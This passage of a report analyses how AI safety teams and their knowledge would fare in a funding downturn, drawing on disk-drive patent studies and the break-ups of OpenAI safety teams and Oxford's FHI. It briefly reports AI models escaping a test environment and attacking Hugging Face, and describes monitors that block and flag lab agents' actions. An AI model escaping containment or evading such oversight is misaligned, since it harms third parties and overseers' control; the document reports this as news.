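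The field as a whole did not shrink for long, if it shrank at all. McAleese's estimate of its size nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, though comparing only those two years could hide a temporary decline.

This is encouraging, but the recovery was helped by conditions that would be missing in an AI downturn. OpenAI released ChatGPT within three weeks of the bankruptcy, and public interest in AI surged. The other big donors were still rich enough to step in, even though technology shares fell sharply in 2022 (Nvidia lost 60% of its value at one point). After an AI crash, the donors best placed to rescue safety groups might have lost the most, and labs could be cutting their own teams.

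An AI downturn would be gentler than FTX's failure in other ways. FTX's money turned out to belong to its customers. Transformer quotes Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, as saying that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that Anthropic's staff had made from shares they earned honestly. Grantees would have less to live on but wouldn't have to repay what they had spent. Shares that fell from $95 to $40 would also keep some of their value.

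Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press in the article KSL published that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They have learned this only partly in AI safety, where Coefficient was due to provide 57% of the 2026 money in the table above.

### Could governments and universities make up the difference?

Government institutes offer the steadiest jobs, because their budgets come from taxes and don't depend on Anthropic's share price. The UK AI Security Institute already employs more safety staff than any other organisation in McAleese's count. But a government that protects jobs at its own institute may not save jobs elsewhere, and a new institute takes time to set up.

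Government research grants are far smaller than philanthropic funding. America's National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research across 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy, so the public share was about $7.5 million a year. If the six funders in the table cut their planned 2026 giving by 35%, they would leave a gap of over $600 million, about 80 times that annual amount.

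Britain's main research funder announced £117 million in 2022 for centres to train doctoral students in AI, enough to fund at least 500 students for four years each. Trustworthy AI was one of many priorities, along with health, the environment and defence. Students who have these places are well protected from a downturn, since the money is committed until their doctorates end. The scheme offers much less to mid-career research engineers with financial commitments such as a mortgage.

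University groups that specialise in AI safety tend to rely on the same philanthropists as the nonprofits. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, one of the best-known groups. If such a grant ended, the group's postdocs might have to leave. Public money could keep part of the field going through a few bad years, but it could not replace a large share of private giving unless governments spent far more than they have so far.

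### Could safety organisations take in displaced researchers?

Safety research already has far more applicants than jobs, and some people expect a crash to send more AI researchers into it. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the total number of posts McAleese counted a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some people will complete more than one fellowship and others will leave the field, but a junior engineer laid off by a lab would still compete with many other applicants.

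The field lacks experienced people who can supervise newcomers, so organisations look for recruits who can work independently from the start and turn away many who might do well with guidance. Research managers are especially hard to find. Zurek adds that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, which should encourage people who have run teams at AI companies.

The cost of taking on some displaced researchers would be manageable. If safety nonprofits hired a hundred of them at $400,000 a year each, including computing and office costs, the total would be $40 million a year, or 4% of what Coefficient planned to give in 2026. But if each mentor could supervise four newcomers, a hundred juniors would need 25 mentors, and the field is already short of mentors. That shortage would probably limit hiring before money did, unless donors had lost far more than 35%.

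A shortage of grantmakers would slow funding further. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world assess AI safety grants. A crash would bring them many new proposals while they were deciding which existing groups to save. Funders could not easily hire more grantmakers, either. Longview went from four to ten in a year, and Zurek suspects that growing much faster would lower the quality of decisions.

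Experienced people also struggle to get safety jobs. One safety organisation received 670 applications for a single job. A senior professional from another field spent eight months going through eight hiring stages, including two work tests that totalled eight hours, for a post managing a small team. A laid-off researcher who needed a new visa sponsor could not wait that long.

The most useful recruits might be people who had already worked on safety inside a lab. They know the subject and have seen how the largest models are trained, and some have supervised others. If a lab cut its safety team, nonprofits would have a rare chance to hire the mentors they lack. If ten of these people each supervised four juniors, there would be room for forty more researchers. But nonprofits would have to move quickly, because any lab still hiring could offer the same people more money.

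## How much of a group's knowledge survives its break-up?

A nonprofit that hired two people from a lab's disbanded safety team would get only part of what the team knew. Anyone can read the team's published papers, but its internal code and data belong to the lab, and the rest of its knowledge is in its members' heads and in the way they work together. The best evidence on how well such knowledge survives comes from companies that made disk drives. When one of them left the business, other companies kept using its patented inventions, but somewhat less often, and use fell most for inventions by large teams.

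### What a researcher can take to a new job

| Kind of knowledge | Example in safety research | What a leaver can usually take |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | A paper on detecting deception in models | All of it |
| Code and data | Test software, model weights, records of incidents | Only what the lab has released |
| Tacit knowledge | A sense of which odd results are worth chasing | General skills, but not the lab's secrets |
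| Working relationships | Two people who routinely check each other's experiments | Nothing, unless the colleague comes too |

Employers normally own the code their staff write at work, so a researcher who copies an internal tool before leaving risks a lawsuit. Writing a similar tool from scratch is safer, and usually takes less time than writing the original did.

A researcher's skills are hard to separate from the employer's secrets. Suppose a researcher knows that a certain training method taught a model to hide its reasoning, and the lab never published the result. Telling a new employer would probably breach a confidentiality agreement. But the researcher is unlikely to forget the result when choosing a training method in the next job, and the old lab would struggle to prove that it influenced the choice. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004)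 notes that employers generally find this kind of borrowing difficult to detect.

If the lab goes bankrupt, its code and records go to whoever buys them. The buyer might own years of incident records but employ nobody who can interpret them. Lucid's buyer avoided this by hiring a few key people as well as buying the rights to the software.

### Patents after a company leaves its industry

Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, studied 57 companies that made hard disk drives between 1977 and 1997, 40 of which left the industry during that time. The study excludes companies that left through acquisition, so it cannot show what happens when a rich lab buys a failing one.

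The disk drive industry is a useful comparison because companies with good engineering could still fail. Several missed the shift to smaller drives, which used existing components but appealed to new customers. The underlying technology stayed much the same, so the inventions of companies that left the industry were still relevant. Similarly, a safety team could do good work at a lab that ran out of money.

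To measure how far knowledge spread, Hoetker and Agarwal counted how often other companies' patents cited each of 5,179 disk-drive patents, year by year. American inventors must list any earlier inventions they know to be relevant, and a patent examiner can add more, so a citation is a rough sign that one company has built on another's work. They left out companies' citations of their own patents because a company that has gone can no longer cite itself, and including those citations would have exaggerated the drop.

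Companies that later exited received about as many citations per patent, while still in business, as companies that survived. After they exited, their patents up to 11 years old received 18% to 40% fewer citations than survivors' patents of the same age. Part of that gap reflects other differences between the companies and their patents. After adjusting for these, Hoetker and Agarwal estimated that a company's exit reduced citations to its average patent by 0.05 a year, or 9%. The effect faded as patents aged. Some patents were still cited often after their company exited. Prairietek made disk drives for only five years, but one of its patents received 106 citations between the company's exit and 1999.

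Hoetker and Agarwal argue that a company's patents, though public, are used less after it closes because a working company serves as a template. A patent describes an invention but contains little about how to make it work in practice or what to try next. Rivals can learn some of this by talking to the company's engineers and by watching which projects it continues, which it drops and which inventions it turns into products. Hoetker and Agarwal cite earlier research by Winter and Szulanski, who found that re-creating a complicated routine takes "many references to an existing working model", which rivals no longer have once the company closes.

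At least two other explanations are possible. Engineers may have assumed that a failed company's technology was no good, or companies may have stopped citing patents whose owners could no longer sue. The second looks weak, because 19 of the 40 companies left disk drives but stayed in other businesses and could still enforce their patents, and citations to those patents also fell.

The losses also varied between patents, whereas both explanations imply that all of a company's patents should lose about equally. Losses were greater for older companies, for patents that built mainly on the company's own previous work, and for patents with many inventors. While a company was active, each additional inventor on a patent was associated with 3.4% more citations, but after the company left, each was associated with 1.6% fewer. This is what one would expect if older companies and bigger teams rely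 more on unwritten habits and shared understanding. Hoetker and Agarwal concede that a loss of reputation may still account for part of the average drop.

The average patent in the study had about two and a half inventors, far fewer than many safety projects have. Extending the estimates to a patent with ten inventors gives a loss of well over a third. Few of the patents had that many, so this is only a guess about the direction and rough size of the effect.

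The study also offers discouraging evidence about whether displaced staff spread their old company's ideas. Disk-drive engineers changed employers constantly, yet Hoetker and Agarwal found no rise in citations to a company's patents after it left the industry. They did not follow individual engineers, however, so they cannot rule out that the companies that hired these engineers used the patents more while others used them less.

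All this concerns knowledge that someone had already written down. Hoetker and Agarwal suspect that unwritten knowledge survives less well, and that some of it disappears altogether. They cite MacKenzie and Spinardi, who found that tacit knowledge of nuclear weapons design could be lost once people stopped designing the weapons, and Benkard, who found that forgetting also occurs in aircraft production.

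### What companies founded by former employees inherit

People can carry much more with them when they leave to found a company together. Agarwal and three other colleagues had already studied spin-outs, companies founded by people who have just left another company in the same industry, among disk-drive makers. About a quarter of new disk-drive makers were spin-outs, including some of the most successful. Franco and Filson (2000), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, report that one company, Shugart, had seven descendants, among them the four largest American suppliers of drives to computer makers in 1991.

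To measure technical knowledge, Agarwal and colleagues compared the data density of each company's drives with that of the best drives of the same size on the market. A company that matched the best in every size it made scored 1. Spin-outs from more advanced parents scored higher throughout their lives, but the difference was modest. If a parent scored 0.2 higher in the year before the founders left, its spin-out scored 0.03 higher on average.

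Spin-outs more clearly inherited their parents' habit of entering new markets early. Of those whose parents had been among the first to sell a new size of drive, 33% did the same, compared with 6.8% of the rest. Spin-outs also survived at a higher rate than any other kind of newcomer, including subsidiaries and joint ventures backed by established companies.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that founders pass on knowledge better than ordinary recruits do. A founder sees the whole business and can change how everyone works, while a recruit may have influence in only one department. Founders also profit from sharing specialist knowledge, which a recruit may guard as a source of power. Founders usually come in groups, and the average spin-out had between two and three from existing companies. All of these founders were senior, and nearly three-quarters had worked in research or production.

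These advantages also limit the comparison with a lab in trouble. Spin-out founders chose to leave, presumably because they thought they had a good idea and could raise money for it. Many left companies that were still operating, so they could watch their old employer and call former colleagues with questions. People who lose their jobs when a lab closes have neither advantage, and the junior ones would find it hard to raise money.

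Franco and Filson offer a more optimistic theory of how knowledge spreads. In their mathematical model, each researcher has some chance of learning everything their employer knows, and can then start a rival company. Researchers accept lower pay at the most advanced companies in return for this chance. The model fits several facts about who founded disk-drive companies and which of them survived. But it assumes that nobody forgets anything and that one person can hold all of a company's technical knowledge. Both assumptions are doubtful when a large team breaks up, because Hoetker and Agarwal found that such teams' patents fared much worse afterwards.

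Agarwal and colleagues also found that companies produced the most spin-outs when they were good at inventing or at entering new markets, but not at both. Engineers at Seagate and Miniscribe developed a 3.5-inch drive that their employers decided not to sell, and some of the disaffected staff founded Conner Peripherals. Something similar could happen at a lab that pays for safety research and then ignores the results. If its senior researchers left together while donors still had money, they could take much of the team's knowledge with them. A year later, after a round of layoffs, the team might no longer exist.

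### An illustration with ten people

A safety team of ten has 45 possible working pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2, counting each pair once). If the team breaks up, the number of pairs that remain depends heavily on who moves with whom. The following figures are hypothetical.

| What happens to the team | People still in safety research | Working pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| All ten move together | 10 | 45 |
| Eight move together and two leave the field | 8 | 28 |
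| Five go to each of two employers | 10 | 20 |
| Two go to each of five employers | 10 | 5 |
| Each goes to a different employer | 10 | 0 |

If a ten-person team splits into five pairs at five employers, a survey that counted only jobs would show no loss, since all ten people are still in the field. But only 5 of the team's 45 pairs of colleagues still work together. If eight people move together and the other two give up safety research, 28 pairs remain.

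The count gives every pair equal weight, but some pairs matter more than others. Two members may have designed every experiment, while another two barely spoke in three years. If either of the two designers leaves the field, the people in the 28 surviving pairs may not be able to finish the project. The count also leaves out new colleagues and the data and computing power the team depended on. People at different employers can still write papers together if their contracts allow it, as academics often do.

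Keeping a team together also doesn't guarantee that it will continue its work. A company that hires all ten members could put them on product development, which would end the research even though every pair of colleagues stayed together. Hoetker and Agarwal note that even a team that moves together has to adjust to new managers and incentives.

They leave open whether an invention spreads further when its inventors scatter or when they stay together. Scattering could help, because a ten-person team split into pairs could teach its methods to five new groups. That seems most likely to work for a mature method with a good paper and public code. When a project is half-finished, its members may be the only people who know why they abandoned the first three approaches, so moving eight of them together is probably worth much more than finding separate jobs for all ten.

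### Which safety research depends on a lab's private records

Much safety research could survive the loss of the people who did it. Other researchers can still read the papers and run any test software the team released on whatever models they can use. This published work is the part of the field most like the disk-drive patents, so people might keep using it but develop it somewhat less.

Research on what happens inside the labs is much more exposed to a break-up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company oversees the AI agents that do its research and engineering work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out. It blocked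 over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious go to people.

Those records could be some of the best evidence on how capable agents misbehave in real work. Someone who had read 50 serious cases a week for a year would have a good sense of which ones mattered. If that person lost the job, Anthropic would keep the transcripts but lose the experienced reader, whose next employer might have no comparable cases to apply that experience to.

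Labs also have reasons to keep some findings secret. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, argued that publishing the details would have shown rivals how to go faster and so increased the danger, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

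He may be right, and commercial interest favors the same position. Whatever the motive, this knowledge would survive in few places if the lab failed. METR's staff have seen it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they worked with Anthropic's data and interviewed its researchers from 12 August to 29 October. They can use what they learned to ask better questions at the next lab they assess, but they cannot publish it for others to build on.

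How much knowledge survives also depends on how many labs cut their safety teams at once. If one lab closes its team, researchers can still ask similar teams elsewhere how they set up their experiments and see which methods they keep using. If several labs close such teams in the same year, researchers may have only the papers to learn from.

Hoetker and Agarwal suggest that governments that fund innovative companies could require them to write down what they know, in case the companies fail. Safety donors could attach the same condition to their grants and ask for code, records of failed experiments and short notes on why a team changed direction. Such notes would preserve some of what outsiders otherwise learn by watching a working group. Donors have less power over the leading labs, which pay for their own research and own the results.

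### If AI systems do more of the research

A group's survival may depend less on its members as AI systems take over more of their work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, designed by Epoch AI, Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction. It did not reach full autonomy, the top of the scale, in any area that Anthropic measured.

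The 26% is a rough figure. Anthropic worked it out from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the risk of having AI systems judge work that AI produced. The figure also covers all of the company's AI research, most of which aims to make models more capable.

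Safety research may use agents at least as heavily as other AI research. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Computing power is an imperfect guide, though, because some safety research needs a lot of human expertise and very little computing.

Agents could help a research group survive the loss of its staff because their work is recorded. A researcher may never write down a hunch, but an agent needs instructions and produces code and transcripts that others can read later. A new team with those records and the same model could rerun the old experiments and see where they went wrong. It would have something close to the working template that was lost when a disk-drive company closed. A team that lost half its members might also keep most of its projects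 going, which Gold Hill's programmers could not have done in 1990.

For now, this works better for carrying out research than for choosing what to research. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, where someone had to decide what to try next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The figure has probably risen since. But Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advanced mainly through AI-assisted rather than fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. An experienced researcher's judgement is therefore still very valuable, and it is the part of a team's knowledge least likely to be in the files.

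Heavier use of agents would also make researchers more dependent on whoever supplies the models and computing power. A researcher who left Anthropic would lose access to its unreleased models, its internal platform and the transcripts. A nonprofit could still run many tests on public models, but it could not repeat an experiment on a model that only the lab has. If a lab failed and its buyer withdrew a model, every outside group that had built its research around that model would have to adapt at once.

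A lab short of money might also decide that agents could replace much of its safety team. The research could then continue for a while with nobody left who could tell good results from bad ones. Anthropic has described a future in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. The Decoder reports that a solution to the alignment problem is least certain in that future, because rare faults might become more common and less well understood. Losing staff would hardly slow AI development in such a lab, but it would leave fewer people to notice the faults.

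The paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes recording how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes on capital, such as computing, instead of people. It also raises the question of whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Separate figures for safety teams would show whether the teams were becoming easier to rebuild after losing staff, or just smaller. Few outsiders could compile these figures today. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and that these releases are patchy.

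## What happened when AI safety groups broke up?

Most people who left AI safety groups as they broke up, at least those whose careers can be traced publicly, kept working on AI safety or governance. Their projects did best when colleagues left together, or when another organisation already had a team doing similar work. OpenAI has lost safety staff several times and usually found replacements, but it also lost senior people who had argued for the research and protected it. These departures happened while AI companies or safety donors had plenty of money, so the people leaving had more choice than they would in a downturn.

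### The departures that led to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" planned to start a project with less product development and more research, according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 with nine other former OpenAI staff, according to Gizmodo.

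Together, the people who left OpenAI could run most of an AI lab. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, OpenAI's most powerful language model at the time. Chris Olah had led the team that studied the inner workings of models, Jack Clark had directed policy, and Daniela Amodei had overseen the safety and policy teams. One forum member believed that many of those who left cared about safety but worked in other roles, often as engineers, and had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and other priorities.

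Anthropic's founders had raised $124 million by May 2021. Anthropic (2021) announced the funding and listed its team's earlier research, which included GPT-3, learning from human preferences, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Some of this work soon resumed. When Anthropic announced a second funding round, of $580 million, it reported progress in working out how small language models produce their answers, which was Olah's subject, and in training larger ones to be helpful and harmless. The founders couldn't take OpenAI's code with them, but they were still working together and had enough money to build new tools.

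OpenAI's main alignment team hardly took part in the founding of Anthropic. At the end of 2020 the team was called Reflection and had seven members. When someone later checked, none of them worked at Anthropic and four were still at OpenAI. On those figures, Anthropic's founding seems to have done little harm to alignment research at OpenAI.

Other forum members accepted the figures but thought they were misleading. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, had left to work independently. Dario Amodei had built and led several of OpenAI's long-term safety teams before his promotion, so he probably still influenced the work. The count excluded Olah's team and the engineers who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety. Some of those engineers went to Anthropic and others to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. The person who made the count then added a note that it did not fully describe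 the split.

The critics were probably right, although they relied partly on LinkedIn profiles and hearsay. Even the narrow count shows some damage, because a team of seven has 21 possible working pairs and the four people who stayed made up only six.

OpenAI rebuilt its alignment team after Christiano left. When one reader of *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered what alignment research the company still had, another replied that Jan Leike had just joined to lead the team. Leike had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that chatbots now rely on. OpenAI could replace a respected team leader quickly because it was growing and had money.

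The breakup at OpenAI created a lasting rival. Anthropic was supposed to focus less on products, but by August 2026 its annualised revenue was an estimated $47 billion, compared with about $40 billion at OpenAI, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

### Where the Superalignment researchers went

In 2023 OpenAI put Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new team called Superalignment. The team had four years to find out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of its computing resources. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to the newsletter Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

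In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) saw the resignations as evidence against OpenAI. He reasoned that because the company had the best models to study, talented staff and immense resources, researchers who feared advanced AI would leave only if it had clearly given up on supporting their work. If the team had simply become unnecessary, he thought, Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable instead of resigning.

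This agrees with what Leike wrote about his own reasons. But Salib underestimated the alternatives. Six days after his article appeared, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue Superalignment's mission. There he would lead work on three subjects, according to the AI news site Data Phoenix:

- Scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly.
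- Weak-to-strong generalisation, which tests whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to behave well.
- Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the safety research themselves.

Anthropic already had people working on scalable oversight, and they were expected to report to Leike. He also used his announcement to recruit. He could continue his research without bringing his old team because his new colleagues knew the subject and had access to a company's computing power.

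At least two others who had worked on or led Superalignment also went to Anthropic. The table shows what six of the OpenAI researchers who left in 2024 did next.

| Researcher | Position at OpenAI | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Led similar research at Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| John Schulman | Replaced Leike | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
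| Pavel Izmailov | Member of Superalignment | Worked on scalable oversight at Anthropic |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Member of Superalignment | Argued publicly that democracies must win the AI race with China |
| William Saunders | Safety researcher | Criticised OpenAI's opposition to a Californian AI safety bill |

The researchers left for different reasons. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov before it closed the team. Izmailov's website briefly listed Elon Musk's xAI as his next employer before he changed it to Anthropic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder Schulman had taken over from Leike, but he too left that summer. He told colleagues that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research and that he wanted to return to hands-on technical work. He may have had a better experience than Leike, or he may have been speaking diplomatically.

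The losses extended well beyond the team. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI remained by late August. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms. Kokotajlo thought people had left separately: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." Goldman names seven others who had left but doesn't say where they went.

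Some of the research also continued at OpenAI. According to Kokotajlo, several of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. A few months after the Superalignment team closed, both companies were still pursuing parts of its research. The break-up may have helped in this one way, since two labs could now try different approaches. But the researchers still at OpenAI had lost the team to which the company had promised computing power, and two leaders senior enough to demand it.

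A smaller group broke up that October. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned to do policy research in the nonprofit sector because he wanted more freedom to publish. He and his colleagues had influenced OpenAI's policy research for years. Obsolete looked at four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI still worked there, though its writer noted that five years is a long time at a start-up.

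OpenAI split up Brundage's AGI Readiness team. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the others went to various teams. Brundage arranged for some projects to go to a new team called Mission Alignment.

### The teams that OpenAI reassigned

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", studying how AI would change the world.

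News reports differed on how much this mattered. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described the group as OpenAI's internal unit for alignment, which would make its closure a serious blow to technical research. According to Data Phoenix, its job was to explain OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and to check that the company's operations were consistent with that mission. Ropek seems to have confused it with a separate research team, since the article quotes that team's blog and job advertisement. The closure probably reduced internal criticism at OpenAI more than it reduced technical research.

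A spokesperson told Ropek this was a routine reorganisation and the staff were doing similar work in their new roles, but couldn't say which teams they had joined. By August, Achiam had left the company too. Any project that Brundage handed to Mission Alignment in 2024 had therefore lost two teams and two leaders in less than two years, even if someone at OpenAI was still working on it.

The Preparedness team had the more important job of testing whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and of designing safeguards. Its leaders changed often. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another research role the next year, according to Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000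 a year plus shares (Fortune, 2025). The following February it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

Scandinaro held the post for about five months. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was also leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over his role, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams.

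OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier report and said that, as it understood the matter, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story and that nobody disputed the new division of work. Scandinaro stayed to study self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

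Whether this counts as a break-up depends partly on how a team is defined. The specialists kept working on the same dangers, but nobody below the head of safety now seems to be responsible for judging all of a model's dangers together, and the head of safety has other duties.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that more capable models needed stronger safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The company also gave a commercial reason, describing the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

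Brockman's argument has some merit, because safety researchers who work beside the engineers can test a model earlier and get faults fixed, whereas a separate team may write warnings that nobody acts on. Google and Meta had already spread safety staff across other teams for similar reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Critics said at the time that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a place in important decisions. They had a new reason to worry in 2026, because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

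In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This is evidence for Brockman's side, since people at OpenAI could still delay a valuable product after the reorganisation. But OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. Some of the testing may have happened while Scandinaro was in charge, and a single delay in the first few weeks is a weak test of the new arrangement.

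OpenAI made both changes in a year when its researchers were recording more time on safety work, so reassigning staff does not always mean less safety research.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford had plenty of money but declined for about four years before it closed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's prospects, including threats to its survival. He and his colleagues later became some of the first academics to study the dangers of advanced AI.

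*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of the institute (FHI) by a researcher who joined in its first months. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they did some work they thought less important because it paid the bills. They studied the ethics of improving human abilities for an EU-funded project, and later examined risks in the insurance industry for the reinsurance company Amlin. Sandberg thinks much of this research was good, but FHI's experience suggests that a group short of money can stay together and still spend much of its time on its funders' questions.

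By the end of the 2010s, FHI had about 40 staff. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. FHI could not spend much of it, because the faculty limited hiring and from 2020 froze recruitment and fundraising.

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a poor match between the institute (FHI) and its host, the University of Oxford. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals and made appointments slowly. FHI wanted to hire quickly from any discipline, and Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. Former staff believed the university was deliberately restricting them, while some people at Oxford regarded the institute as difficult and careless about rules. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails.

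The freeze damaged FHI gradually, as younger researchers left when their opportunities ran out and FHI could rarely replace them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created its programme for young scholars, resigned in August 2021. He wrote to Bostrom, praising his intellectual leadership but criticising his management. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator.

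In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. It cleared him in August, but by then FHI's staff had been unable to consult their director for more than half a year.

To save FHI, staff considered having a chief executive handle management while Bostrom kept control of research. They also considered joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. None of this happened, partly because people valued their connection to Oxford. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

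FHI's largest team had already left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It had grown from a programme on AI governance that Allan Dafoe launched in 2017, and it became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By McAleese's count, the centre had about as many positions in 2025 as all of FHI had at its peak. It might have done well whenever it left the university, because it was large and worked on an increasingly popular subject. But if it had waited until 2023, it would probably have had fewer people to take with it because of the hiring freeze.

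The senior researchers who stayed at FHI until near its end went to different places. Toby Ord remained at Oxford, where he works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that aims to build safe AI, Eric Drexler continues to work on AI governance and strategy, and Anders Sandberg joined a new research centre for long-term futures. All four still work on subjects they studied at FHI. Sandberg writes that the junior researchers have "gone on to great things", which is encouraging, but he was a colleague who was fond of them.

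The harm done by their separation is harder to judge. Ideas such as existential risk had spread far beyond Oxford, so other people could develop them. But some projects stopped. Jan Kulveit had led a team forecasting the spread of Covid-19 and was offered a grant to expand the work worldwide, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult. FHI had also let researchers spend years on subjects, such as AI safety, before most universities took them seriously. At a farewell gathering, Ord suggested that perhaps nothing would replace FHI, and that this might be all right.

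### What would carry over to a downturn

The cases differ in how people left and what was waiting for them.

| Group | Did members move together? | Where could they go? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic | Yes | A new company they created |
| Superalignment | Mostly separately | Rival labs, or other teams at OpenAI |
| Mission Alignment | No | Other teams at OpenAI |
| Preparedness | Mostly stayed where they were | The same company |
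| Centre for the Governance of AI | Yes | An independent version of their own programme |
| Other FHI researchers | No | Universities, nonprofits and companies |

Anthropic's founders and Dafoe's group each left as a team, and both went on to build large organisations. This agrees with the disk-drive research, which found that companies founded by groups of senior colleagues did unusually well. But these are also the groups people remember, and a team that left together and never raised money would be much harder to find.

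Such failures would be more common in a downturn, especially for researchers who need a lot of computing power. Anthropic raised its first money within five months of OpenAI's announcement, and FTX's founder led its next round. After an AI crash, investors might refuse to fund a similar company, however good its founders were. A governance group needs little more than salaries and an office. Ten people at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, which a single large grant could cover. Policy researchers could therefore copy Dafoe's group even in a poor year, while people who study the largest models would usually need to join an existing lab.

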